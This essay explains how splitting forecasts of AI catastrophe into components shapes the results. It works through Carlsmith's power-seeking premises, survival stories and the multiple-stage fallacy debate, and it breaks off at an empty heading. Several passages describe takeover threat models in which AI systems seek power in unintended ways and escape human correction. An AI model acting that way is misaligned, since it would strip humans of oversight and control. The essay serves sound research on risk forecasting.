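# How the Choice of Components Shapes Forecasts of AI Risk

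## What it means to break a forecast into parts

Forecasts of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often start by splitting one hard question into several easier ones. The forecaster estimates each part and combines the estimates by arithmetic. A way of splitting the question is called a decomposition, and each part is called a component. A component can be an event with a probability, such as the signing of a treaty, or a quantity with a value, such as the computing power needed to train a certain system. The method is much older than the debate about AI, and it appeals to AI forecasters because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

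A forecast of whether AI will destroy humanity or permanently strip it of power can be broken into the steps that would lead to disaster or the ways humanity might survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes the first approach. It uses a chain of six premises to estimate a probability of about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) takes the second and describes four ways to survive. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, very powerful systems may have goals that leave people alone, or people may reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would threaten them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In one of the paper's illustrative calculations, each has a 50% chance of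 success if the earlier ones have failed, so the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

The two figures are similar only by coincidence. Carlsmith forecasts to 2070 and considers only systems that seek power because of faults in their objectives, whereas Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and include misuse by terrorists. A forecaster has to either split the question somehow or guess at the whole, and neither paper shows that its own split is the right one. Carlsmith's only defence is that the premises represent his main uncertainties in "'chunks' that feel roughly right to me". Cappelen and colleagues give fuller reasons for starting from survival. Doing so obliges optimists to say how they expect humanity to survive, and each story points to a different safety strategy. Those are good reasons for writing the paper that way, but they do not show that dividing survival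 into these four stories will give a more accurate probability than some other division.

### Conjunctions, disjunctions and partitions

Carlsmith treats AI catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that it occurs only if every listed condition holds. Other analysts treat it as disjunctive, so that any one of the listed conditions is enough. The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that a conjunctive outcome can be no more probable than its least probable condition, while the probability of a disjunctive outcome is at least that of its most probable condition. The entry calls both models simplifications, since a disaster might follow from A and B together or from C alone.

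Whether a forecast is conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on which outcome one names. In the survival-stories paper, the same situation is conjunctive when described in terms of destruction, because all four safeguards must fail, and disjunctive when described in terms of survival, because one success is enough.

Disjunctive lists are easiest to handle when they form a partition, a set of categories that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Forecasters can then add the probabilities of the categories. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. Their five categories are nobody, states, institutions, individuals and the AI itself. These can overlap, since an AI system might also set out to kill during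 a war between states, and adding the probabilities would count that case twice. Critch and Tsimerman therefore place each scenario in the earliest category that fits it, so this war belongs under states. This prevents double counting, but the last category then includes only killing by AI that fits no earlier category, and its probability would change if the list ran in a different order.

A complete partition can still be useless. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, an earlier taxonomy of AI risks to society, give the example of sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every disaster but teaches nothing. They argue that a taxonomy is useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions, and they chose theirs, which is based on who is accountable, with that in mind. This is a sensible test for a policy document, but a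 forecaster needs a further one, because a split that suggests good policies may still lead people to bad probabilities.

### The chain rule

The arithmetic of a conjunctive forecast rests on conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that certain others have happened. The probability of B given A is written P(B|A). For three events, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

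Suppose a forecaster pictures 100 equally likely futures (the numbers here are invented). In 50 of them, someone builds a highly capable AI system by a certain date (A). In 20 of those 50, the developers lose control of it (B), and in 10 of those 20, nobody ever regains control (C). So P(A) is 0.5, P(B|A) is 0.4 and P(C|A and B) is 0.5. Their product is 0.1, which matches the 10 futures in 100 in which all three events happen.

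The rule holds for any events, independent or not, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence. Using unconditional probabilities instead is a serious mistake. Across all 100 futures, the probability of losing control is 0.2 and the probability of losing it for good is 0.1. A forecaster who multiplied 0.5 by 0.2 by 0.1 would report 1%, a tenth of the correct figure.

### Why the choice is harmless in principle

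A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. One law is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. Joyce (2009) names Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, three founders of the theory of subjective probability, among those who defended the requirement of coherence on practical grounds.

A coherent forecaster reaches the same probability however the question is split. Suppose we sort the same 100 futures by whether a serious public accident with AI happens early on. It happens in 60 of them, and only 3 of those end in permanent loss of control, perhaps because the accident frightened governments into acting. Of the 40 futures without such an accident, 7 end in loss of control. The total probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.1 again, because sorting the futures differently doesn't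 change how many end in loss of control. The same holds for every exact decomposition, meaning one whose components together determine the probability of the original event.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) made this point in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* long before anyone applied it to AI. Their example was the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years. An analyst can calculate it from the probability of an oil embargo and the chance of a crisis with and without one, or from the probability that effective new methods for using solar energy arrive and the chance of a crisis with and without them. They compared this to surveying, where one can calculate the distance between two points using any convenient third point. In a companion report, *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, Brown and Lindley (1978) observed that a perfectly coherent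 person would have no use for such methods, because that person's direct judgment would already agree with every legitimate analysis.

Actual forecasts depart from this ideal in three ways: people's probabilities are not coherent, their lists of possibilities are incomplete, and different components remind them of different precedents.

Incoherent probability judgments are common, even among experts. Lindley and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain on the first day at 0.4, and the chance of rain on the second day, if the first is wet, at 0.8. The chance of two wet days must then be 0.32, yet the forecaster, asked directly, says 0.2. They also report one author's judgments about the likely cause of a co-author's death: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for unnatural causes. These cover every possibility and should add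 up to 1, but the total is 0.95. If specialists in probability make such errors with four categories, we should expect larger errors with events that nobody has ever seen. The laws of probability show that the numbers are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

An incomplete list can distort even a coherent forecaster's estimate. Carlsmith describes his product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. Leaving out a survival story has the opposite effect, making destruction look too likely. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few odd candidates, such as a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems, and place most of them under the existing four stories. They also note that one could add an entry for "other survival stories", a residual category that would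 make the list complete.

Less obviously, the choice of components can affect which precedents a forecaster considers. A precedent is a past case or pattern taken as evidence about a component. Cappelen and colleagues have a component for a worldwide ban on dangerous research, and there they discuss the agreements against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning. Carlsmith has no component for a ban. He considers international restraint when he estimates whether somebody will deploy dangerous systems, and his precedent is climate change, which makes him pessimistic. These cases are all evidence about whether countries can hold back together. An ideal forecaster would weigh them all under either decomposition, but a person with limited time tends to weigh the ones that the wording of the component brings to mind.

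### Why forecasters decompose at all

Given these problems, a forecaster might prefer to guess at the whole question directly. There are several reasons not to.

One reason to break a forecast into parts is that doing so exposes its assumptions, which can be useful even when no one multiplies the parts together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces routes from a first failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to an outcome from which there is no recovery. It requires a separate argument for each step, so that evidence that AI could do serious harm isn't taken as evidence that it could cause extinction. The paper assigns no probabilities, and it objects to multiplying one universal list of factors, because different factors matter on different routes.

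Breaking a forecast into parts can also show where people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups had little to discuss if they only compared these numbers, so they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. According to a summary of the project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' cruxes were largely different. The concerned group's top cruxes tended to be about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

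*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project, found a similar contrast. It interviewed 21 experts and 3 "superforecasters", people with strong records in general forecasting, and turned their answers into 75 questions bearing on AI extinction risk. Superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about concrete harms, while experts gave more weight than superforecasters did to questions about alignment. *Conditional Trees* calls this weak evidence. The samples were small, and all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from the effect of opinion.

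If people do have different cruxes, a single decomposition will suit some of them better than others. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on drawing out experts' reasoning, attributes this to people thinking with different basic concepts, or "primitives". Someone who believes in a general "institutional competence" may treat questions about two crises as nearly the same question, while someone who judges governments crisis by crisis needs both. The essay suggests that each person forecast on the other's tree of questions. Published arguments are also hard to line up. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches the steps in several of them but warns that the matches are inexact.

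Another reason to decompose a forecast is that there may be good data on a part when there is none on the whole. Decomposition also has some experimental support. In two experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, sometimes directly and sometimes by way of a related event. The answers that went through a related event were more accurate, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. This result carries over to AI only by analogy, because there is no known answer against which to score an estimated chance of AI catastrophe. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* mathematically expresses the random error in a decomposed estimate as a function of the characteristics of its component judgments, so the benefit of decomposition depends on which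 components one picks.

### Hidden degrees of freedom

A degree of freedom here is a choice open to the analyst that can change the result. Statisticians have the same worry when researchers do not disclose how they chose to analyse their data. The choice is hidden when the analyst does not report the alternatives, so readers see the components and the final number but cannot tell what a different split would have produced. This need not be dishonest, since often the analyst has never tried a different split.

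Brown and Lindley describe a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe in November 1977. He could take the figure from an extensive March 1976 study and multiply it by the growth since then. He could also take the number in one sector of Poland, for which there was a reliable intelligence estimate, and divide it by that sector's share of the total. Both formulas were arithmetically sound and used something he knew, but they gave him quite different probability distributions for the same quantity, and these pointed to quite different defence decisions.

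If he had stopped after one formula, he would have had a plausible estimate and no sign that anything was wrong. Brown and Lindley call it naive, though not rare, to collect only as many judgments as the model needs, because then the forecaster never discovers the incoherence. The same criticism applies to an AI forecast built on a single chain of steps with one probability for each. Those probabilities cannot contradict one another, even if they conflict with what the same forecaster would say if the question were divided differently. Carlsmith went further by adding a version of his argument with three premises and another with the premises reversed, and all the versions implied about 5%. But he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the way he divided the question made no difference.

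## How the number of steps changes the product

An outcome that requires six things to happen is less likely than one that requires only three of them, so a long product of conditional probabilities should often be small, and a small result alone is no sign of error. But critics argue that Carlsmith's 5% is also small partly because he split the question into six parts and expressed moderate doubt about most of them. Both sides accept the chain rule but disagree about whether people can estimate the conditional probabilities it uses.

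### Six premises, or three

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Strategic awareness means that they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over humans. All six premises cover the period up to 2070.

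| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
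| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about the second is that collections of specialised systems, with no overall plans of their own, might do most of the work. He found the third the hardest to think about. Safe systems might be fairly easy to build, and testing, regulation and the threat of liability might make unsafe ones unattractive. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. The fifth is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.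 When he raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

The appendix has a three-premise version that drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three. Carlsmith assigns 65% to the feasibility of APS systems, 35% to the difficulty of building safe ones, and 20% to a catastrophe once unsafe ones exist. He lowers the second figure from 40% because he no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer unsafe systems would be tempting to deploy. The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%. It should be at least as high as the 5.1% from the longer version, since any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three. Carlsmith rightly regards differences of this size as noise, but he was trying to keep the versions consistent and did not quite succeed.

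He also reworded both versions positively, so that they ask how humanity might be fine. The shorter one gives a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build, and failing that, an 80% chance that the unsafe ones will not cause a catastrophe. Any one of these is enough, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

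0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545

The six-part positive version, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, also comes to about 95%. Carlsmith wrote these versions mainly to counter the feeling that scepticism is more respectable, which can lead people to give a low probability to whatever claim they are considering. He did not expect them to help much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

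### The Trump forecast and the multiple-stage fallacy

The name for the alleged error is older than Carlsmith's report. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver's article listed six stages Trump would have to pass. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. A 50% chance of passing each stage gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six. By the following spring Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, implied 74%.

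In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe three faults in multi-stage forecasts. Forecasters may multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to condition on the earlier stages but fail to imagine how much they would have learned by then. They may also overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Finally, because people tend to give middling probabilities, listing enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to keep adding them.

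Yudkowsky infers from the market price that the last two stages deserved something like 90% and 80%, numbers that would have sounded reckless in advance. But the forecast is still very low after correcting those two stages. Silver's figures give Trump a 6.25% chance of passing the first four, and 74% of that is 4.6%, three times the original product. Either much of the error lay in the early stages or the result was a surprise, and we cannot tell which from a single nomination. The market price also reflected months of campaign news, so it is only a rough guide to the conditional probability that Silver should have given in August. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted in May 2016 to "a big mistake", which he blamed instead on making his early forecasts without a statistical model.

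Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that all his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote in the original post explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business was conditional on society not having collapsed. He also knew of no serious alternative route to revival, and he had wanted the estimate to be high enough for him to sign up. But he agreed that it is very hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has actually watched the first few surprising things happen, and he took that as a reason to trust such predictions less.

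Kaufman defended the method by pointing to businesses, which routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who get through each step towards a purchase. These estimates are fairly accurate, and much more accurate than guessing the final rate directly. Long products can therefore work when the inputs are good. A business gets conditional percentages by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, but nobody has such a count for Carlsmith's fourth premise.

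### Moderate doubts, multiplied

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried that the report's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He argues that somebody who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each step somewhere near 50%, so splitting an argument into n required steps pulls the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

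The closeness to the geometric mean is weak evidence. Carlsmith's six figures range from 40% to 95%, and many carefully considered sets of numbers would have a product between 1.5% and 12.5%. If a pull towards 50% had determined his answers, going from six premises to three should have multiplied the total by eight. The total hardly changed, but he deliberately made the two versions agree, so this doesn't rule out such a pull.

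Soares's argument doesn't depend on the pull being towards exactly 50%. If a forecaster splits an outcome with probability p into n steps, the product of the conditional probabilities equals p only if their geometric mean is p^(1/n), which gets closer to 1 as n grows. For an outcome with a probability of 77%, that mean is about 92% over three steps and 96% over six. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% for any step can reach at most 53% with six steps, 28% with twelve and 8% with twenty-four, however strong the evidence. Soares likewise concludes that as the steps accumulate, the conditional probabilities should become so extreme that further splitting can't push the total any lower.

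The 77% in that example is Soares's own figure, from giving the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%. To check himself, he then quickly estimated the six premises of the longer version at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Adding the premise about incentives should have changed nothing, because he put it at 100%, yet his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems fell from 95% to 90%. Some drop would be legitimate if the longer version demanded more, but this one was inconsistent, and it went in the direction he had predicted even though he was watching for it. He took it as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the problem, and said his actual probability was higher than either product. These are one person's rounded, off-the-cuff answers, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

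The number of steps also can't explain why Soares and Carlsmith disagree, since Soares gets 77% and Carlsmith 5% from the same three premises. The first premise contributes little to the gap (85% against 65%). Most of it comes from the last, where Soares says 95% and Carlsmith 20%. Soares thinks that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will probably be able to kill everyone, so there may be no lesser disaster to learn from. He also expects civilisation to waste any warning it does get. Carlsmith told Soares that he placed more weight on optimistic possibilities for many variables, and that these added up. That could be a considered view of the world or a reluctance to say 95%, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

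### A common cause behind the steps

Soares argues that later steps are much more likely once the earlier ones have happened, because a world that has already got through several surprising stages probably contains some underlying force that drives all of them.

Suppose a forecast has six required steps and there are two kinds of world. With probability 0.3 we live in a world where each step has a 0.95 chance, perhaps because competition between AI companies overwhelms every safeguard. Otherwise each step has a 0.3 chance. Within either kind of world the steps are independent. The probability that all six happen is:

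(0.3 × 0.95⁶) + (0.7 × 0.3⁶) ≈ 0.2205 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.22

Suppose a forecaster ignores the two kinds of world and estimates how likely each step is on its own. Every step then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495. Multiplying six of these gives about 1.5%, when the right answer is about 22%. Yet each of the six inputs is an accurate unconditional probability, and a cautious person would feel comfortable giving 0.495.

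The correct conditional probabilities rise from 49.5% for the first step to 67%, 83%, 91%, 94% and 95% for the next five. They rise because each success is evidence that this is the dangerous world. After three successes, the probability of being in that world has gone from 30% to 93%, so later successes can raise it only a little.

A forecaster who knows to condition can still get the product wrong. They might adjust in the right direction at every step but only half as far as necessary, saying 58% where the answer is 67%, then 66% where it is 83%, and so on. The product would be about 7%, less than a third of the true figure. Kaufman conceded this difficulty, and the error grows with the number of steps. In the same example with only three steps, the correct probability is about 28% and the product of the unconditional probabilities is about 12%. Doubling the number of steps lowers the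 correct probability by a fifth and the unconditional product by seven-eighths.

A cause of this kind can also lie in the forecaster's way of thinking. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post defending the view that staged estimates come out too low, points to general assumptions that affect a forecaster's estimates for several of Carlsmith's premises at once. Someone who believes that incentives usually outweigh caution will give high probabilities to both the second premise and the fourth. A forecaster who doubted such premises and then saw them come true should revise the assumption behind those doubts and start to trust whoever predicted the whole sequence. But people find it easier to imagine a particular event than to imagine themselves with a different outlook. The post cites a mathematical result in which an idealised reasoner comes to expect the next statement from a simple source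 to be true after seeing enough earlier ones turn out true. The result holds only in the limit of a very long series, so it doesn't show how much to revise an estimate after three or four premises.

Trouble at one stage can also make trouble at the next less likely. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise only 65% partly because early accidents might make people careful. With this kind of dependence, multiplying unconditional probabilities makes the outcome look too likely. Whether the product is too low therefore depends on which kind of dependence is stronger, and counting premises can't settle that because it depends on facts about AI and governments.

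### Which side gets the conjunction

Soares replied that Carlsmith's positively worded versions, which ask about survival and reach the same result, don't answer the objection because they make the case for survival disjunctive. Moderate uncertainty about each of n chances to escape pushes the probability of survival towards (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which is 63 in 64 for six chances and 7 in 8 for three. This lowers the probability of doom as much as before, because rewording each premise as its opposite changes how the question feels but not its structure.

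Soares suggested testing the structure with an argument in which survival is the outcome with several requirements. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take that problem seriously and deal with it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He used them to show that a person with the same modest approach to probabilities could arrive at a 5% or a 77.5% chance of doom, depending on which outcome had to meet the list of conditions.

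Carlsmith found the example helpful but thought it depended almost entirely on whether humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity were certain to survive with all three conditions in place and had a 40% chance otherwise (another invented number), its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%. The example therefore gives no good reason to believe in a 77.5% chance of doom. It does show that one can write a plausible-looking conjunctive argument for either side, and that both can be criticized for treating something helpful as if it were required.

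Carlsmith's own premises, at least the later ones, come closer to being necessary for a catastrophe. Any scenario in which AI permanently takes power from humanity will involve more than a trillion dollars of damage, so requiring that damage excludes very little. A catastrophe could more easily happen without the second and third premises. Carlsmith acknowledges that somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy them by accident, but he told Soares that he did not think such cases made up more than half the risk.

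Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related objection. Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thought he should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely. He compared this to a strategy board game, where a good player looks for positions from which a win is nearly assured. One such position might be an agreement among the leading AI developers to slow down, with safe systems helping to police other developers. The two questions are equivalent in principle, but Lifland expected the first to produce lower estimates of risk. A reader of Carlsmith's premises tends to picture one AI system, or one group of them, and to ask whether it will take over, but safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that does. If this is very hard to ensure, some of the premises may deserve very high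 probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that the report could have said more about it. He resisted asking about a good future in general, because that would bring in human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland's point about the number of developers is a good one, but it calls for the same care as any other long product. If each of 20 developers had a 95% chance of behaving safely and their choices were independent, the chance that all of them did would be only 36%. But developers copy one another's safety methods and answer to some of the same governments, so their choices are not independent and the true figure would be higher.

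### How conjunctive is the argument really?

Carlsmith's more general reply to Soares was that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, and that a good formulation shows how conjunctive an argument is without exaggerating it. For example, a prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be split into steps and given a tiny probability. Other predictions are too specific in less obvious ways. A rule against listing many steps would protect all of these predictions from scrutiny, so Carlsmith thinks forecasters need to judge where an argument naturally divides.

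He also suggested making common causes into premises. If Trump's chances in 2015 depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated the probability of that directly, while leaving some room for him to win without it. In the invented example above, a forecaster would start with the 30% chance of being in the dangerous world. They could then multiply the separate steps within each kind of world, because the steps are independent there. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for common causes included a very rapid rise in capabilities and general incompetence in how civilisation responds. He saw less of a link between how difficult alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives, except that both bear on whether people like Yudkowsky are right about AI in general. Even that kind of link matters when estimating a probability, because if a pessimist's first three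 predictions come true, the fourth becomes more credible even if the events are otherwise unrelated.

Carlsmith thought the criticism might call for a different probability on only one premise, the fifth. He had been considering changing it to allow for a closer connection between a trillion dollars of damage and a complete loss of control. Raising it from 40% to 80%, with everything else fixed, would double the total to about 10%.

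Carlsmith was less willing to accept that he had split the argument into too many steps. He said that even the intuitive case for worry has at least two parts, because advanced AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die as a result. He considered three parts close to the minimum, since reasonable people can have largely separate doubts about whether AI will come by 2070, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail to cope. Using too few premises can also hide how much an argument assumes. Carlsmith thought it might be valuable to expand his six premises into many more to expose the requirements hidden in them, but he did not try it.

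Soares's formula supports this last point, though he doesn't mention it. When n is 1, a pull towards 1 in 2ⁿ is a pull towards 50%. If people drift towards the middle when they are unsure, then someone who guesses the chance of an AI catastrophe directly will drift towards 50% too, which makes the answer too high if the event is unlikely. Dividing the question into steps changes the number that the answer is pulled towards, but it doesn't remove the bias. Carlsmith makes the broader point in a footnote that possible biases in one method don't show that another method is better.

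This casts doubt on what people put into the chain rule, not on the rule itself, and the word "fallacy" tends to blur the difference. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy was analysing an event in stages or making the particular mistakes he had listed. Another passed on a remark from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters there used staged estimates all the time. That is only an anecdote, and it concerns questions about near-term world events, on which forecasters get regular feedback. The evidence that staged estimates are systematically too low is no stronger. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that they are, but its author had often seen people claim that experience proves this and had not found good evidence for it.

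### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 online exchange, Yudkowsky again cited Carlsmith's 5% as an instance of the fallacy. He described it as allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which looked absurd when companies were openly doing so. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, which is a narrower claim, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same participant agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, because AI could take over even without those incentives. This objection is that the premises leave out a route to takeover, so it would hold even if every conditional probability in the chain were correct.

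Others in the 2025 discussion accused pessimists of the same error. A common argument for doom is that many things will change at once when AI systems become powerful enough to escape human correction, and that developers are unlikely to handle all the changes correctly at the first attempt. For example, with 20 changes and a 95% chance of handling each, the chance of success is only 36%. A 90% chance of success would require about 99.5% for each change, which sounds wildly overconfident but may be reasonable for the later changes if a good method for one tends to work for the others. This reasoning raises the pessimists' later probabilities of success, just as it raises Carlsmith's later probabilities of disaster.

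In early 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made the accusation against a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and had estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone or take control from humanity. The estimate rests on five ways of escaping, so it resembles the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues more than Carlsmith's chain. The blogger gave 10% to nobody ever building superintelligent agents, 70% to ordinary training making them safe, 70% to better methods working if ordinary training fails, 60% to the world shutting AI down after a near miss, and 20% to AI being unable to defeat humanity even then. Disaster requires all five to fail:

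0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because he had explicitly conditioned each estimate on the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe having failed. He also thought the comparison with Silver was unfair, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas AI being misaligned by default would not come close to guaranteeing that everyone dies.

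Harms replied that people can claim to have conditioned each step on the earlier ones without having done so. He objected especially to the blogger's use of an "outside view" of each step, meaning a judgment from general experience that sets the details aside. As an example, he imagined splitting the next hundred years into single years and asking, for each, how likely humanity is to survive superintelligent AI given that it has survived so far. For a distant year such as 2093, 99% feels like a modest answer, but multiplying a hundred such answers implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. This is absurd because people who had lived safely alongside superintelligence for decades would have excellent reason to expect another safe year. The example also shows that splitting a question into many steps can raise an estimate of doom as well as lower it.

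Whether the blogger's own figures go wrong in this way depends mostly on the two 70% figures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that any given approach works 95% of the time if it is easy and 45% of the time if it is hard. Each approach then has a 70% chance of working before any is tried. If ordinary training fails, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the chance that better methods will succeed drops to 49%. That one change raises the estimate from 2.6% to 4.4%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that his second 70% already allows for the first failure. In that case he must have given better methods well over a 70% chance to begin with, and it would be fair to ask him why.

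## What happens when outcomes are missing from the list

If Bentham's Bulldog overlooked a sixth way for humanity to escape, his 2.6% would be too high even if all five of his figures were right. Carlsmith's 5% would be too low if he overlooked a route to disaster. Forecasters can try to allow for what they have missed, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that people are bad at this.

### The car that won't start

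The best-known of these experiments used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the fault-tree experiments in 1978, in a paper later reprinted as *Fault Trees* (2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design.

Three groups of college students saw versions of a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the fuel system, the starting system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". The other two groups each saw only three of the named branches and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch. They were told that the named branches probably didn't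 cover every possibility.

One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree blamed those three for 39 of the 100 delays, and "all other problems" for 7.8. Students who could not see the three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 delays under "all other problems", six times as many, but they only doubled the figure. They blamed most of those 39 delays on the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, whose combined share rose from about 53 to about 85.

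This comparison doesn't show which group knew more about cars, and the full tree may have led students to blame mischief too often. But all the groups answered the same question, and only the diagram differed.

A second experiment confirmed the result. In it, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is the closer parallel to a forecast of AI risk, because the incomplete list lowered people's estimate of the probability of failure itself and didn't just change how they divided a fixed total.

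The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same "pruning bias", people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

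*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations. People may judge a category by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability. They may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and so assign a missing cause to one of the categories shown. Or they may trust that a credible diagram includes everything important. The experiment found that availability broadly threatens such estimates, and that ambiguous categories add to the problem where designers can't eliminate them. Trust in the diagram explained none of the effect. This suggests that forecasters need to think of particular things they might have left out, and that a general warning, like the one the students had in front of them, will not do much.

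### Four survival stories

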